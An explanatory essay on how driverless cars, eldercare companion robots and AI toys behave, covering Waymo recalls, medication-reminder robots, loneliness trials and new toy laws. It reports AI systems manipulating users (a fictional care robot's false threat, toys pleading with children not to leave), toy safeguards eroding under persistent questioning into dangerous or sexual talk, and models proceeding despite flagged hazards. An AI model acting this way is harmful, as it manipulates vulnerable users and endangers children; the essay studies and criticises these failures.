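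Neither statement shows whether the correction worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and the period since was much longer, so most incidents could have come after the correction even if the rate had dropped sharply. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number is confidential, so outsiders cannot work out a rate. Waymo's reply is encouraging, but the period it covers includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it.

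The record shows that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the company had described the problem as fixed, and that the company continued to operate them at school hours in the meantime. However, a query does not establish that the correction failed.

### The officer behind the traffic

Another failure did end in a collision. On May 8, 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Other vehicles then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' (2026) account of Waymo's recall filing.

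A person knows that an officer's order to stop applies until somebody cancels it, even if the officer is no longer in view. The car apparently behaved as if the order lasted only while it could see the officer. Expressed as SLEEC rules, the difference is between "stop while an officer is signalling" and "when an officer signals, stop until an officer releases you". The two rules produce the same behaviour in any test where nothing blocks the car's view of the officer.

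The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6 and filed the recall on November 19. That was six months after the crash.

### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, for cars that enter closed freeway lanes, five months after it had tried to solve a closely related problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six times in April when its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where work was going on.

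Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second explanation describes the same kind of fault as the school bus one, since a reasonable aim again took priority over a barrier meant to protect people. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the cars' priorities, improved how they recognise construction zones and made them slow down if they might be in one. It began to resume freeway trips on June 25.

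Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. This time it had no software fix ready when it filed the recall, which covered all 4,488 of its cars. It took them off freeways nationwide after California had barred them from its freeways.

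The Waymo that tried to pass the highway patrol in California had met a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls meeting one soon after he moved to California. He didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police, which seemed like common sense. A careful driver doesn't need to know every procedure, because she can tell that people with flashing lights want her to stay back and that she loses little by waiting.

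### Safer than average and still badly behaved

A car can therefore be much safer than the average driver and still behave badly. It encounters stopped school buses so rarely that it could mishandle every one without much effect on its crash rate. Waymo's defenders tend to answer questions about buses with the overall record. After the Austin videos appeared, a spokesperson told The Independent that the cars had 12 times fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians than people do. That is a good reason to want more such cars, but it doesn't show whether they will stop for a school bus.

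Besides preventing collisions, a school bus's stop arm lets a seven-year-old cross the road without judging the speed of each car, but only if virtually every driver obeys it. Kuipers thinks norms exist to protect this sort of trust. A car that passes the bus makes the crossing less dependable for the next child, even if it hits nobody.

Waymo has a serious argument for not suspending its service. The hours Austin named add up to more than eight a day. If Waymo's passengers had driven or hired a driver during those hours instead, the company's figures imply that there would have been more injury crashes, and some of the victims might have been children.

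But Waymo had a third option, which was to keep its cars off streets with school bus stops while the buses were running, much as it later took them off freeways but left them in the city. Riders would have had slower trips, but most of the general safety benefit would have remained. An overall benefit can justify letting the cars operate, but it doesn't justify running them in the one situation where the company knows they are failing if it can avoid that situation with little loss.

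A fair judgement also requires a failure rate. Nineteen violations would disqualify any human driver, but a whole fleet committed these. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which it could use to calculate that rate. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. The cars may do it less often than people. Yet the five drivers in Austin show how low a standard that can be, and a careful and competent driver who could see the children would have waited.

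The British Act is a useful standard because it requires self-driving cars both to make roads safer overall and to drive as safely as a careful human driver. Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its cars meet the first requirement, but the incidents with the buses, the officer and the cones are evidence that in some situations they don't meet the second. A regulator should check those situations separately and not let a good average make up for a failure in one of them. It can't require perfection, because a fleet that drives millions of miles a week will sometimes make mistakes. But repeated failures after a repair should count more heavily than the first, because a careful driver who has been caught passing a school bus takes special care at the next one.

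Obeying every rule may not be enough either. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall vehicle, that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

That comparison assumes the human was driving at the same speed as the car when the child appeared. It measures reactions, in which machines have an obvious advantage, and leaves out how fast the driver chose to approach. By Waymo's rounded figures, a car doing just under 16 miles an hour and braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the child (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). Because the car was near a school at drop-off time, NHTSA is investigating whether it showed "appropriate caution" before the child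 came into view, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

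## How should a companion robot treat an older person?

A companion robot lives with the person it serves, talks to her every day and may try to influence what she eats or whether she takes her pills, whereas most people on a street need a driverless car only to keep out of their way. The robot can follow its instructions exactly and still treat her, or other people, badly.

The care robot in *Robot & Frank* first cooks vegetables for its owner, Frank, and suggests gardening, which bores him. It agrees to help with his burglaries because planning them makes him livelier than gardening did. Its instructions cover only Frank's health, so it doesn't consider the harm to the neighbour who loses his jewels.

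The robot also manipulates Frank. It persuades him to look after himself by saying that if it fails, it will go back to the warehouse and lose its memory. Later it admits that it said this only to coerce him. A better robot would take account of people other than its owner and would be limited in how it could influence its owner.

### The robot that reminds patients to take their medicine

Michael and Susan Anderson programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to bring patients their medicine and remind them to take it. As they explain in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the robot has three duties: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it and to respect the patient's autonomy. It violates that autonomy if it reminds the patient too often or is too quick to notify an overseer, typically a doctor. Each duty is binding unless another one overrides it.

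The Andersons used a learning program to derive a general principle for settling conflicts between these duties from a set of cases in which people had judged what was right. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The learning took place during software design, so the robot doesn't change its principle on the ward.

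For each medicine, the doctor enters when it is due, the greatest harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the greatest benefit of taking it and how long that benefit would take to disappear. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty, and the results change over time.

In an invented example, each duty gets a whole-number score from −2 (severe violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). A patient refuses a blood thinner at 10 a.m. Her doctor has entered a maximum harm of 2, reached after six hours, and no separate benefit, because the pill prevents clots but won't make her feel better. If the harm grows steadily, it reaches a full point at 1 p.m. Until then, the robot accepts her refusal and leaves her alone.

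The table gives the scores at 1 p.m., along with those for a painkiller that has a maximum harm of 0 and a maximum benefit of 1.

| Medicine and option | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner: accept the refusal | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Blood thinner: ask again | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Painkiller: accept the refusal | 0 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Painkiller: ask again | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

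If the robot accepted her refusal of the blood thinner now, it would fail to prevent harm, so it asks again. If she still says no, it e-mails the doctor, because the Andersons' robot notifies the overseer once the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit. If she refuses the painkiller, she loses only a modest benefit, so the robot accepts her decision and tells nobody. AZoRobotics also uses a painkiller as its example of a refusal the robot accepts.

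The totals are the same for both medicines, so a robot that only added up its scores would accept both refusals. Under the learned principle, any harm is a reason to challenge the patient, but a lost benefit is one only if it is large.

The doctor's figures are the weak point because they leave out the patient's reason for refusing. She may be refusing the blood thinner because she has started to bruise badly, and none of the robot's inputs include that. When it reports her refusal, the robot should at least include her reason. MedEthEx, the Andersons' earlier program, accepted a refusal if it was fully the patient's own free choice, but the robot's principle has no such exception, even though the Andersons assume its patients are competent adults. Asking a competent adult once more does her little wrong, but asking every ten minutes until she gives in would be bullying. She should also know,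 before she accepts the robot, what it will report and to whom.

The Andersons also describe a fuller version called EthEl, which would do rounds of a care home, offer to fetch drinks and find a nurse for anyone in distress. Their slides, hosted by Internet2 (2017), list seven duties for an eldercare robot, including keeping commitments and preventing immobility. The duties to do good and minimise harm refer only to the patient, so a robot with this list would have no clear reason to refuse to help Frank with a burglary. It couldn't help him because its six possible actions, such as reminding, warning and charging its battery, don't include picking locks. A robot with many more abilities also needs a duty to people other than its owner.

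### Does pretended affection deceive people?

A robot can remind someone to take her pills without seeming fond of her, but makers of companion robots often want them to seem affectionate. Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that simulated affection is deceptive. If a woman feels better because she thinks the robot is glad to see her, her pleasure depends on a false belief, and whoever gave her the robot has encouraged that belief. Most people want to be loved, not just to feel loved, so this is a concern even if she never finds out.

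Others answer that pretence can be harmless when everyone knows about it. People cry at films without thinking that the actors have died, and a man can enjoy stroking a robot cat that he knows runs on batteries. If he would still enjoy it after somebody reminded him that the cat was a machine, his pleasure doesn't depend on deception.

Dementia makes this test harder to use, because a person may accept the reminder and forget it within an hour. If she is happily stroking a robot cat she believes is alive, correcting her all afternoon would be unkind. But if she is saving her dinner for it, the belief is hurting her and somebody should step in.

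Designers have more control over what a robot says than over what people imagine about it. "I missed you" is a false claim about the robot's feelings. "Good morning, you were going to ring your sister today" is friendly without making such a claim. A maker would lose very little by avoiding the first kind of sentence, unless it relies on such sentences to sell the robot.

People can also become attached to a robot without being deceived about it. Older South Koreans often compare Hyodol, a talking robot for the home, to a friend or grandchild, according to *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*. People get attached to houses and old cars too, and attachment isn't a problem in itself. It becomes a problem if a company exploits it, if the robot takes the place of people, or if someone removes the robot without warning.

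### What else an older person may gain or lose

Amanda and Noel Sharkey weigh the independence that robots can give older people against possible losses of human contact, privacy and control. A robot that fetches things and gives reminders may let a man stay in his own home longer, but his daughter may visit less because the robot tells her he has eaten. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* cites research suggesting that robots for housework or remote communication may reduce family visits, but also research in which companion robots reduced loneliness.

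A robot like Hyodol may put much of a person's privacy at risk. It asks its users every day about their mood, pain, meals, medication and sleep, and shares all its monitoring data with their guardians and local welfare centres, according to *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*. Sharing the data can bring help quickly, but a woman who thinks of the robot as a grandchild may tell it things she would never tell a welfare office. In *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*, researchers used data on people's interactions with Hyodol to flag those at risk of depression. The method caught most of them but raised many false alarms, so some people could get a worried call about an illness they don't have.

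An older person's control depends partly on whose orders the robot follows. If a son can set it to keep reminding his mother not to eat biscuits, she loses some say over what she eats in her own home. Her instructions should come before his on matters that concern only her, unless she lacks the capacity to decide.

Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from the ways people depend on one another, raises a deeper objection. It holds that good care is a relationship between people and not only an outcome. Suppose two women are equally clean, well fed and up to date with their medicine. One has a carer who notices that she is quiet and remembers that today is the anniversary of her husband's death. The other has a robot that does every task correctly. Care ethicists would say that the second woman is missing part of good care.

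This challenges the view that only behaviour matters. A robot could mention the anniversary too, but it wouldn't share the woman's sadness or be giving up any of its time for her. The objection shows that a family or care home would be wrong to count the robot as her company and send the people away, not that the robot is behaving badly. Some people would also rather have a machine than a stranger help them use the toilet, and a robot that carries laundry may give a nurse time to sit and talk. To behave well, the robot must therefore make room for human carers, for instance by suggesting a call to a friend when its owner wants to chat.

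### Do companion robots reduce loneliness?

If companion robots greatly reduced loneliness, that would be a strong reason to accept some of these risks. The best recent trial, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025), found a small benefit, with an important complication. It randomly assigned 73 lonely people aged 65 or over, all living alone in or near Tokyo, either to have a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks or to wait and get one later.

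Among the 68 people who finished the trial, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it, on a scale from 20 to 80. The estimated effect was 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.9. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that a meaningful difference would be 7 points. The participants also knew whether they had a robot, which may have influenced their answers.

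However, trained operators, working in shifts day and night, wrote the replies that BOCCO emo read out. Murayama and Takase expect the result to apply to automated robots too, because users of those describe similar experiences. But the benefit may have come from having a sympathetic person on call, and the trial can't separate that effect from the robot's. The trial also can't support the Sparrows' objection, since some of the kindness was real.

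The security company SECOM, which helped provide the operator service, paid for the trial and helped collect the data. It had no role in the design or analysis, though Murayama has received funding from the company.

The participants' contact with other people hardly changed, so there was no sign that the robot was replacing friends and family, at least within a month. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) later analyzed 67 participants, including those who received the robot after the comparison ended. Loneliness fell more among participants who had less social contact to begin with, but Murayama and Takase warn that they can't credit the robot with this pattern because the analysis had no comparison group.

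Pooling trials doesn't settle whether companion robots reduce loneliness. Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, found only three randomised trials that measured loneliness, with 190 participants in total. On average, loneliness was 0.67 standard deviations lower with the technology, but the confidence interval ran from 2.57 lower to 1.23 higher. That range includes both a huge benefit and serious harm, so the effect is better described as unknown than as absent. They also found a small overall reduction in depression, but it came mainly from programs that trained thinking skills. Programs designed for companionship had no clear effect on depression.

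Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from 19 studies with 1,083 participants, but they included studies without control groups. People may join a study when they feel especially lonely and then improve anyway, so the randomised trials deserve more weight.

Robot pets may reduce loneliness more than robots that talk. *Digital bridges to social connection* found that pets reduced loneliness in two studies, while conversational robots made no clear difference in two others, one of which involved younger people. Psychiatric News Alert's *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) describes a pilot trial with 50 older people and their caregivers. Scores for positive emotion rose from 40.7 to 45.9 among the older people who received a robot cat or dog, and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 among those still waiting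 for one. The ratings came from the caregivers, who knew which people had a pet.

Part of the benefit may have come from other people, since owners showed off their robot pets and talked about them. The researchers suggest comparing the robots with stuffed animals. If stuffed animals work as well, families could get the same benefit without a device that has microphones.

The evidence for ElliQ, the talking companion that New York State gives to older people, is weaker. Most people who answered a survey said ElliQ had reduced their loneliness, according to The Robot Report, but people who disliked the robot may have been less likely to reply. The researcher Broadbent said a randomised trial should come next.

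It is also unclear whether any benefit lasts. In *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, five women aged 85 to 90 showed no consistent improvement on psychological scales, although four of them wanted to keep using the robot. Wanting to keep a robot is a good reason to have one, even if it doesn't improve the person's health, but it isn't a reason to cut back on visits.

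### China's rules on attachment

On November 30, 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots. Developers must make it obvious that a robot is a robot, and people must be able to stop it, according to Global Times. Developers of robots for older people must assess the risks and design against excessive dependence, emotional manipulation and "inappropriate inducement". For long-term companions, developers must also consider whether users will find it hard to stop using them, and give users a way to leave a conversation or end the relationship.

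The most distinctive rule forbids developers to design or train a robot to increase how long people use it or how emotionally attached they become to it. A robot can comply with this rule even if people become attached to it or use it all day.

To comply, a designer would first have to remove any reward for minutes of conversation from the robot's training. This change is easy to check but may not be enough. Suppose a company trains its robot on users' ratings, and lonely users give high ratings to a robot that begs them to stay. The robot could learn to plead even though nobody chose attachment as a goal. The designer should also test directly for pleading, flattery and attempts to make users feel guilty, and drop versions that use them.

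The rule should also affect which version a company sells. Suppose people talk to version A for an hour a day and to version B for 35 minutes, but version B's users ring their friends more often and feel less lonely. A company that chooses A because people use it more is optimising for use, even if the software contains no instruction to do so. The Andersons' list of duties includes minimising "non-interaction". To follow the rule, a designer would have to read this as a duty to check that a patient is all right, not to keep her talking.

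An older person should be able to end a conversation with the robot easily. If a woman says she wants to be quiet, the robot should stop without asking whether she is sure or telling her that it will be lonely. She should also be able to turn off the chat and keep her medicine reminders, so that she doesn't have to put up with the companion to get the help. The film robot's story about losing its memory is the kind of emotional manipulation that developers are supposed to prevent.

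Labelling the machine as a robot doesn't prevent every kind of deception. Users of a system like BOCCO emo also need to know that a person may be reading their messages.

The guidelines are not a mandatory product standard, according to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026). But on December 2 another ministry proposed developing one for humanoid robots. The standard would bar these robots from encouraging emotional dependence and let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). So far the ministry is only asking whether to start the project, and drafting could take 18 months. The main drafters include the robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot, which know the technology but would also have to follow the rules.

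Regulators will find it hard to prove what a company was aiming for, but they could ask for the measures it used to compare versions of the robot, the targets it set its staff and the results of its tests for dependence. They could also ask what happens when a customer stops paying. A company that has spent two years encouraging a widower to talk to its robot every evening shouldn't switch it off overnight because his bank card has expired.

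## How should a robot that looks after children behave?

A four-year-old has much less say over a robot than an older woman, who can tell her companion robot to be quiet or send it back. The child's parents agree to the robot on her behalf, perhaps because they need two hours to work, and it has to serve them as well as her. This usually causes no trouble, but sometimes what suits the parents is bad for the child.

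A toddler is still learning what to expect of other people. Unlike a widower who talks to a machine every evening, she doesn't have seventy years of human company to compare it with. If the robot responds whenever she wants attention and never objects when she shouts at it, she may expect the same of her friends. Its designer therefore has to think about what it teaches her as well as what it does for her.

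### The robot nanny argument

Noel and Amanda Sharkey gave the best-known warning about childcare robots in their 2010 paper *The crying shame of robot nannies*. They worried mainly about babies and children up to five whose parents leave them with a robot for most of the day.

Young children bond with robots easily. In one study the Sharkeys cite, a humanoid robot called QRIO spent five months in a day-care centre, and toddlers hugged and touched it more than they did a teddy bear. In another, preschool children who played with the robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog described the two in much the same way, but they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO 39 times.

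The Sharkeys argue that this bond can't give a child what she needs. For a young child's emotional tie to her main carer, which psychologists call "attachment", to be secure, the carer has to work out what the child wants and respond to that. QRIO giggled when children patted its head. But a child crying because she has lost a toy needs different treatment from one crying because somebody has hurt her, and a robot that classifies both faces as "sad" may tell both children to cheer up.

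Babies also look to their carers to find out what is dangerous. In a well-known experiment, ten-month-olds reached what looked like a drop but was safely covered by a clear panel. They crawled on if their mothers smiled and backed away if their mothers looked afraid. A robot in the mother's place would have to predict what the baby was about to do and judge whether it was sensible for that particular baby.

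The Sharkeys conclude that a child raised mostly by a robot would be insecurely attached at best, and might develop a disorder. They have no direct evidence, because nobody could ethically run the experiment. The closest evidence is Harry Harlow's work with baby monkeys in the 1950s. The monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy and were braver when it was there, but they grew up rocking themselves and behaving oddly with other monkeys. A robot does far more than a dummy, so Harlow's results are a reason for caution but only weak evidence of how a child would turn out. The Sharkeys accept that a couple of hours a day with a robot is probably no worse than television.

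They also warn that the law may protect children less from emotional neglect as robots get better at preventing injuries. A British court sentenced two parents to two years in prison for leaving a 16-month-old alone about three times, for up to three hours at a time, although there was no evidence of physical harm. If a robot had been watching the child and could have called the parents home quickly, neglect would have been harder to prove.

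### What the critics replied

*Interaction Studies* printed the article in 2010 with a set of commentaries. In one of them, *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, Bryson predicted that no company would want liability for harm to children, so makers would sell the robots as toys or monitors, with disclaimers on the box. She expected parents to then treat the robots much as they treat television. Her own worry was that some children might come to prefer robots to people because robots are more predictable.

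In *Strange carers*, Petters, Waters and Schonbrot (2010) thought that children with part-time robot carers would still form their main bonds with people, and that the quality of human care would probably determine how they developed. Others disagreed about how old children should be, and how long they could be left with a robot. According to the Sharkeys' response, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Ruiz-del-Solar would let a robot mind children over five who would otherwise be home alone, while Zoll and Spielhagen feared that even short periods could affect attachment.

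The Sharkeys replied that they had chosen the extreme case on purpose, just as engineers test a system until it breaks and then work backwards. They also accepted that robot nannies would more likely come into use unnoticed, as busy parents gradually left a helpful gadget in charge for longer.

Almost all the commentators agreed that a robot shouldn't bring up a child by itself. They disagreed about part-time use, and nobody had the evidence to settle the question. A designer can still act on the point of agreement by having the robot limit its hours with a child and hand an upset child back to a person.

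### A child tells the robot a secret

An article in the Great Bend Tribune raises the question of whether a companion robot should tell parents what their child has told it in confidence. Suppose a seven-year-old tells her robot that her babysitter, a cousin, hits her, and asks it not to tell anyone. The robot has duties both to respect her confidence and to protect her, and her parents are normally entitled to know who is hurting her.

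Protection should come first, because the cousin may hit her again and a seven-year-old can't be expected to weigh that risk. But her parents aren't always the right people to tell. If she had said that her father hits her, a summary in the family's app could put her in more danger. A designer could specify the following:

| What the child says | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| She likes a boy in her class | Leaves it out of anything it reports |
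| She broke a vase | Suggests that she tell her parents, and doesn't tell them itself |
| Her cousin hits her | Says she was right to tell and that it has to get help, then alerts a trained person, who contacts her parents |
| Her father hits her | Does the same, but keeps it out of the family's app, and the trained person contacts child protection |

The trained person is necessary because the software will make mistakes. If 100,000 robots each have one conversation a day with a child and wrongly flag one conversation in 10,000, they will raise ten false alarms a day. Sending these straight to the police would put innocent families under suspicion. The robot also shouldn't question the child, since leading questions can change what she remembers.

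Parents should know before they buy the robot that it will report some things to others instead of to them. Some parents will refuse to have it in the house, and they have the right to do so.

The robot must never promise secrecy, because it may have to break the promise. *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (Jolyen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media published tests of five talking toys already on sale, and some had promised to keep secrets. The worst outcome is that a child confides in a toy, nobody reads what she said, and she believes she has asked for help. A maker that can't pay for trained staff should at least have the toy tell the child that it can't help with the problem and that she should talk to a teacher or another adult she trusts.

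### A child orders the robot to hurt someone

The same article gives the example of a child who tells a robot to pour a hot drink on a baby sibling. The robot's duty not to injure the baby obviously outweighs its duty to obey, so it should say no plainly. Mott (2024), in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, found that indirect politeness is a poor way for robots to respond to unethical commands, and a six-year-old might not recognise a hint as a refusal.

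The order may not sound harmful. For example, the child could tell the robot to hold the cup over the cot, and then to tip it. The models in Alt's tests often flagged a hazard and went ahead anyway, so a separate limit should stop the arm from carrying hot liquid within a metre and a half of a child, whoever gives the order and however they word it. After refusing, the robot should put the cup out of reach and call an adult.

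But the girl may grab the cup herself. The Sharkeys ask whether a robot should restrain a child, and admit that it is hard to object if she is about to run into traffic. They fear that allowing this could lead to "authoritarian robotics", in which the robot takes doughnuts from her to stop her getting fat.

A designer can avoid this slippery slope by specifying when the robot may restrain a child. It might be allowed to hold her only if she or somebody else is seconds from serious injury and nothing gentler would work. It would have to let go as soon as the danger passed, and report what it had done. Holding her back from the doughnut fails the first condition, even if her father has told the robot to keep her off sweets. He can set that rule, but he should enforce it himself.

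The Sharkeys' other objection, that a robot may misread what it sees, is harder to answer. A robot that mistakes a game for an attack will grab a child for no reason, which is much worse than moving a cup by mistake. Until robots are much better at recognising danger, designers should let them move objects and block a child's way, but not hold children. An adult therefore has to be close by, and should hold the child's hand near a road.

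### What talking toys have said

The machines that children already have are much simpler. In 2025 the US consumer group PIRG tested four toys with AI chatbots, including a teddy bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy. Testers asked about dangerous objects and adult subjects, and said they had to leave. The National (2025) reports that Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sex in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that one toy brought up sexual ideas the testers hadn't mentioned, and that two sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

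OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma bear, audited it and soon put it back on sale. Kumma had improved when PIRG tested it again in 2026.

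This is the kind of exclusion Kuipers's argument requires, but a supplier imposed it, and only after outsiders had tested a toy that was already on sale. Suppliers also make it easy to build another chatbot. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG's staff built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major AI platforms in under 15 minutes.

All seven toys in PIRG's 2026 tests gave some information about where to find things like knives, matches or bleach, and two explained step by step how to light a match, according to CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny talked about sex for the second year running, ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026) reports.

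Getting the toys to talk about sex took persistence. In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, PIRG's R.J. Cross says that the Bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and those of another toy, the GoLabs AI Panda, after 30 to 40. Few small children would question a toy that persistently. But the Panda remembered earlier conversations, and switching it off and on didn't restore its safeguards, so an older brother's conversations could leave it unsafe for his sister. A five-minute safety test would have missed these failures. Young children may also ask some dangerous questions straight away, such as where to find matches.

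Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings for the toys PIRG had flagged. In 2025, a small robot called Miko 3 pleaded with testers when they tried to leave. It no longer does this, and parents can now turn off its chatbot and keep the games.

Common Sense Media tested the AI toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and rated 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children. Only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said that a toy had said something inappropriate, and a third weren't sure. Neither number measures the rate in ordinary play, because the testers deliberately raised sensitive subjects and parents miss much of what a toy says.

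### What happens when young children play with one

Most of these tests used adults. In March 2026, University of Cambridge researchers published a study in which they watched young children and their parents play with Gabbo, an AI toy made by Curio. It was the first such study of an AI toy on general sale, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026).

Gabbo said nothing about drugs or sex. Its main fault was poor turn-taking in conversation, which caused misunderstandings and kept interrupting the children's games. It also suited one child at a time, whereas children of this age need to play with other people. One boy said Gabbo was his friend, and a girl told it that she loved it. Gabbo didn't say "I love you" back. Goodacre, one of the researchers, thinks a toy has a responsibility to make clear that it is a computer without feelings.

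The study shows that a toy can avoid every forbidden subject and still be a poor playmate. It can't show whether months with such a toy would weaken a child's ties to her family, as the Sharkeys feared.

### Toys that talk and machines that supervise

The toys in these tests are companions. None of them could take a knife from a toddler, so a parent who leaves one in charge has left the child alone. There is a real market for talking toys (Miko's maker claims to have sold more than 700,000 units), but not for robots that can safely mind a small child. 1X's NEO has arms, but the company sells it for housework.

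Bryson was therefore right that makers would sell toys and not nannies, but less right that they would play down what their products can do. Common Sense Media found that advertisements for some toys labelled 13+ showed children aged three to eight, and makers present these products as "friends". A disclaimer may protect the company in court, but it doesn't help a five-year-old understand that her friend is a chatbot.

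### How should a companion end?

In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced it was closing after a funding round failed. Its robot Moxie, which cost about $800, talked with children aged five to ten. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so parents had to prepare their children for it to stop working. Embodied later released software that let owners run Moxie from a computer at home, though this took some technical skill.

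When Moxie was switched off, a child who thought of it as a friend lost something, though the robot did not. A company that encourages such a friendship should plan for how it will end before selling any robots. It could set aside enough money to run the servers for a year, make sure stories and games work without them, and give parents several months' notice. The robot should say goodbye truthfully. It could tell the child that the company is closing and that this isn't her fault, but it shouldn't say that it is dying or will miss her.

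A subscription can cut a child off from her robot companion every month. Common Sense Media found toys advertised as always available that limited free use to 30 hours a month. A child who played for an hour and a half a day would use up her hours in 20 days, then lose her companion for the rest of the month unless her parents paid. Any limit should be daily, so that the child goes off to do something else and her parents don't feel pressure to pay.

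### The law on AI toys

California has banned making or selling toys for children under 16 that include a companion chatbot, meaning one that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The governor signed the law on September 10, 2026, and it expires on January 1, 2031 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026).

New York followed on November 24 with a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, which starts on February 22, 2027. Sellers risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years*. The Toy Association, which represents the industry, opposes such bans and would rather study the products' safety.

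The industry's view has some merit, since Kumma and Miko 3 both improved within a year. But the Bunny didn't, and children were playing with all three in the meantime. A temporary ban is easiest to defend for the youngest children. Common Sense Media advises against AI toys up to the age of five and urges caution from six to 12, so California's limit of 16 goes well beyond that advice.

Both laws are aimed at relationships, so a maker might escape them by removing a toy's memory and its questions about feelings. The toy would then be less likely to foster dependence, but it could still tell a child where the knives are.

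The federal government has done less. A Senate bill introduced in October 2025 would bar companies from giving minors access to companion chatbots and require them to verify users' ages (Klein, 2025, *Congress Wants to Protect Kids Using AI*). The federal product safety agency had issued no formal guidance on AI toys by early 2026, according to Mondaq's *Playtime With AI*. The European Union adopted a new Toy Safety Regulation in 2025 that requires manufacturers to consider children's mental health as well as physical dangers, but most of it won't apply until August 2030.

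A bill proposed in Maryland in February 2026 comes closest to addressing the Sharkeys' concern. It would stop makers from marketing AI toys as emotional companions or substitutes for parents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026). But it would apply only to toys. California defines a toy as something for children to play with, so its ban covers a talking bear but probably not a household humanoid that parents leave in charge of a toddler. The main protection for a child left with such a robot is still neglect law, which applies to the parents.
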